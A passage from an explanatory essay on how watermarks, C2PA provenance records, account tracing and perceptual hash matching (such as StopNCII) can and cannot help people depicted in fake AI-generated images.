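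The perfect score applies only when the watermark is still there. If someone removes it, the picture belongs in the third row, along with every honestly signed photograph. The researchers also signed the records with a certificate they created themselves. A checker that accepts only approved signers would have flagged that certificate, though an approved signer could make the same omission.

The danger for a private individual is a false picture that appears to come with proof. An employer may take a compromising photograph more seriously if it has a valid provenance record than if it has none.

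### Marks in open-weight models

Watermarking is weakest when people run the model themselves, because they can leave out the watermarking program. Nemecek and colleagues turned off the one that comes with Stable Diffusion XL so that it wouldn't interfere with the mark they were testing.

Developers can instead train the model so that every picture it generates carries the mark. This is harder to bypass, but the user still has the weights and can alter them. Zhang and colleagues removed two image watermarks, one of which was trained into the model this way, and they removed that one without changing the model.

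Gowal and colleagues expect watermarks to be particularly easy to remove when the encoder or decoder is published, because attackers can study it directly. An open version could also help people attack a private version from the same family, they say. They therefore consider preventing forgery more important than preventing removal in open systems, and say that security against attackers with full access needs more work.

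Article 50 applies to open-source systems as well as hosted ones, which gives developers a reason to include a mark. Businesses that build products on these models will probably keep it, as will users who have no reason to hide what they are doing. But the mark works only if the person making the picture leaves it in, which a harasser is unlikely to do.

### Tracing a picture to an account

A victim often wants to know who made the picture, and a watermark could in principle contain this information. A 33-bit account number can distinguish 8.6 billion accounts, and SynthID-O's message has room for four such numbers. Gowal and colleagues describe using the message to tell different models and customers apart, but they do not say that Google puts individual users' account numbers in its marks.

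The public checkers don't reveal who made an image. OpenAI, for example, tells users that a positive result doesn't show who created the content or why. This protects people who make harmless pictures anonymously, such as a satirist in a repressive country. C2PA records can name a creator, but people can leave their names out.

Even without a watermark, a provider that has kept generated images or their fingerprints may be able to search them for a reported picture and find the account that requested it. Gowal and colleagues explored this kind of search for SynthID and found that, unlike a watermark, it is more likely to report a false match than to miss a real one. As with a face gallery, false matches increase with the size of the database, so they recommend keeping fingerprints only for a limited time. If a victim discovers a picture a year later, its fingerprint may already have been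 deleted.

Victims usually can't find out for themselves who owns the account used to make an image, because the provider will normally require a police request or a court order before revealing it. Even then, the account may lead only to a disposable email address. Tracing is most useful when the suspects are a small group of known people, as they often are at a school or workplace. An investigator can then compare the time and network address of the image request with what those people were doing. None of this works for a picture made on the harasser's own computer, because there is no account.

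### Removing copies

Getting a picture taken down often helps the person depicted more than finding out how someone made it. The removal rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers both genuine and AI-generated intimate images, so a victim doesn't have to prove which kind a picture is. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

Evidence of AI generation is more useful when a false picture isn't sexual, because the Act doesn't apply and the victim has to convince a moderator or an employer that the scene never happened, which a watermark could help them do.

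Platforms can compare new uploads with hashes of intimate pictures that people have reported, to stop those pictures from reappearing. StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL has run since 2021, lets adults report pictures this way. Software on the person's device computes the hash, and only the hash goes to StopNCII and the participating companies, which include Meta, TikTok and Reddit. Take It Down, from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, offers a similar service for pictures of people under 18.

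The cryptographic hash in a C2PA record would be no good for this, because re-saving the picture would change it completely. Matching services need a perceptual hash, which summarises the picture's coarse pattern of light and dark. Small edits change only a few bits. If $h$ and $h'$ are the hashes of the reported picture and a new upload, the platform reports a match when

$$\sum_i |h_i-h'_i|\le T$$

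where each bit is 0 or 1 and $T$ is the largest number of differences it accepts. A higher threshold catches more edited copies but produces more false matches.

Hash matching doesn't need a watermark, and it works whether the picture came from a hosted service, an open-weight model or a camera. It also avoids the main problems of a face gallery. The hash describes one picture, not a face, so the platform doesn't need biometric data from the victim or from anyone else who uploads a photograph. A person can submit the hash before anyone posts the picture, which is valuable if someone is threatening to publish it.

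But the person needs a copy of the picture to compute its hash, and many victims know only that a picture is going around a group chat they can't see. A new picture of the same person has a different hash, so a harasser who can generate one in seconds can make them faster than the victim can add their hashes to the list. Companies that don't participate won't check the list, and encrypted messaging services generally can't compare private messages with it on their servers. StopNCII also handles only intimate images, so it can't help with the picture of the man holding a beer.

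### Pictures that nobody checks

Even a watermark that works perfectly has to reach the people who see the picture. Suppose that 40% of harmful false pictures come from services that mark their output, that 95% of those marks survive, and that viewers check one picture in ten (all invented figures). The checks would then expose only

$$0.40\times0.95\times0.10=3.8\%$$

of the pictures. If platforms checked every upload and displayed the result automatically, the share would rise to 38%. Making the mark itself slightly more robust would barely matter by comparison.

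Automatic labels would still miss pictures from models that don't mark their output and pictures people send each other privately. They would do the least for someone shown in a fake intimate image. A student's classmates, for example, may already know that the image is fake, and a label wouldn't stop them from keeping it.
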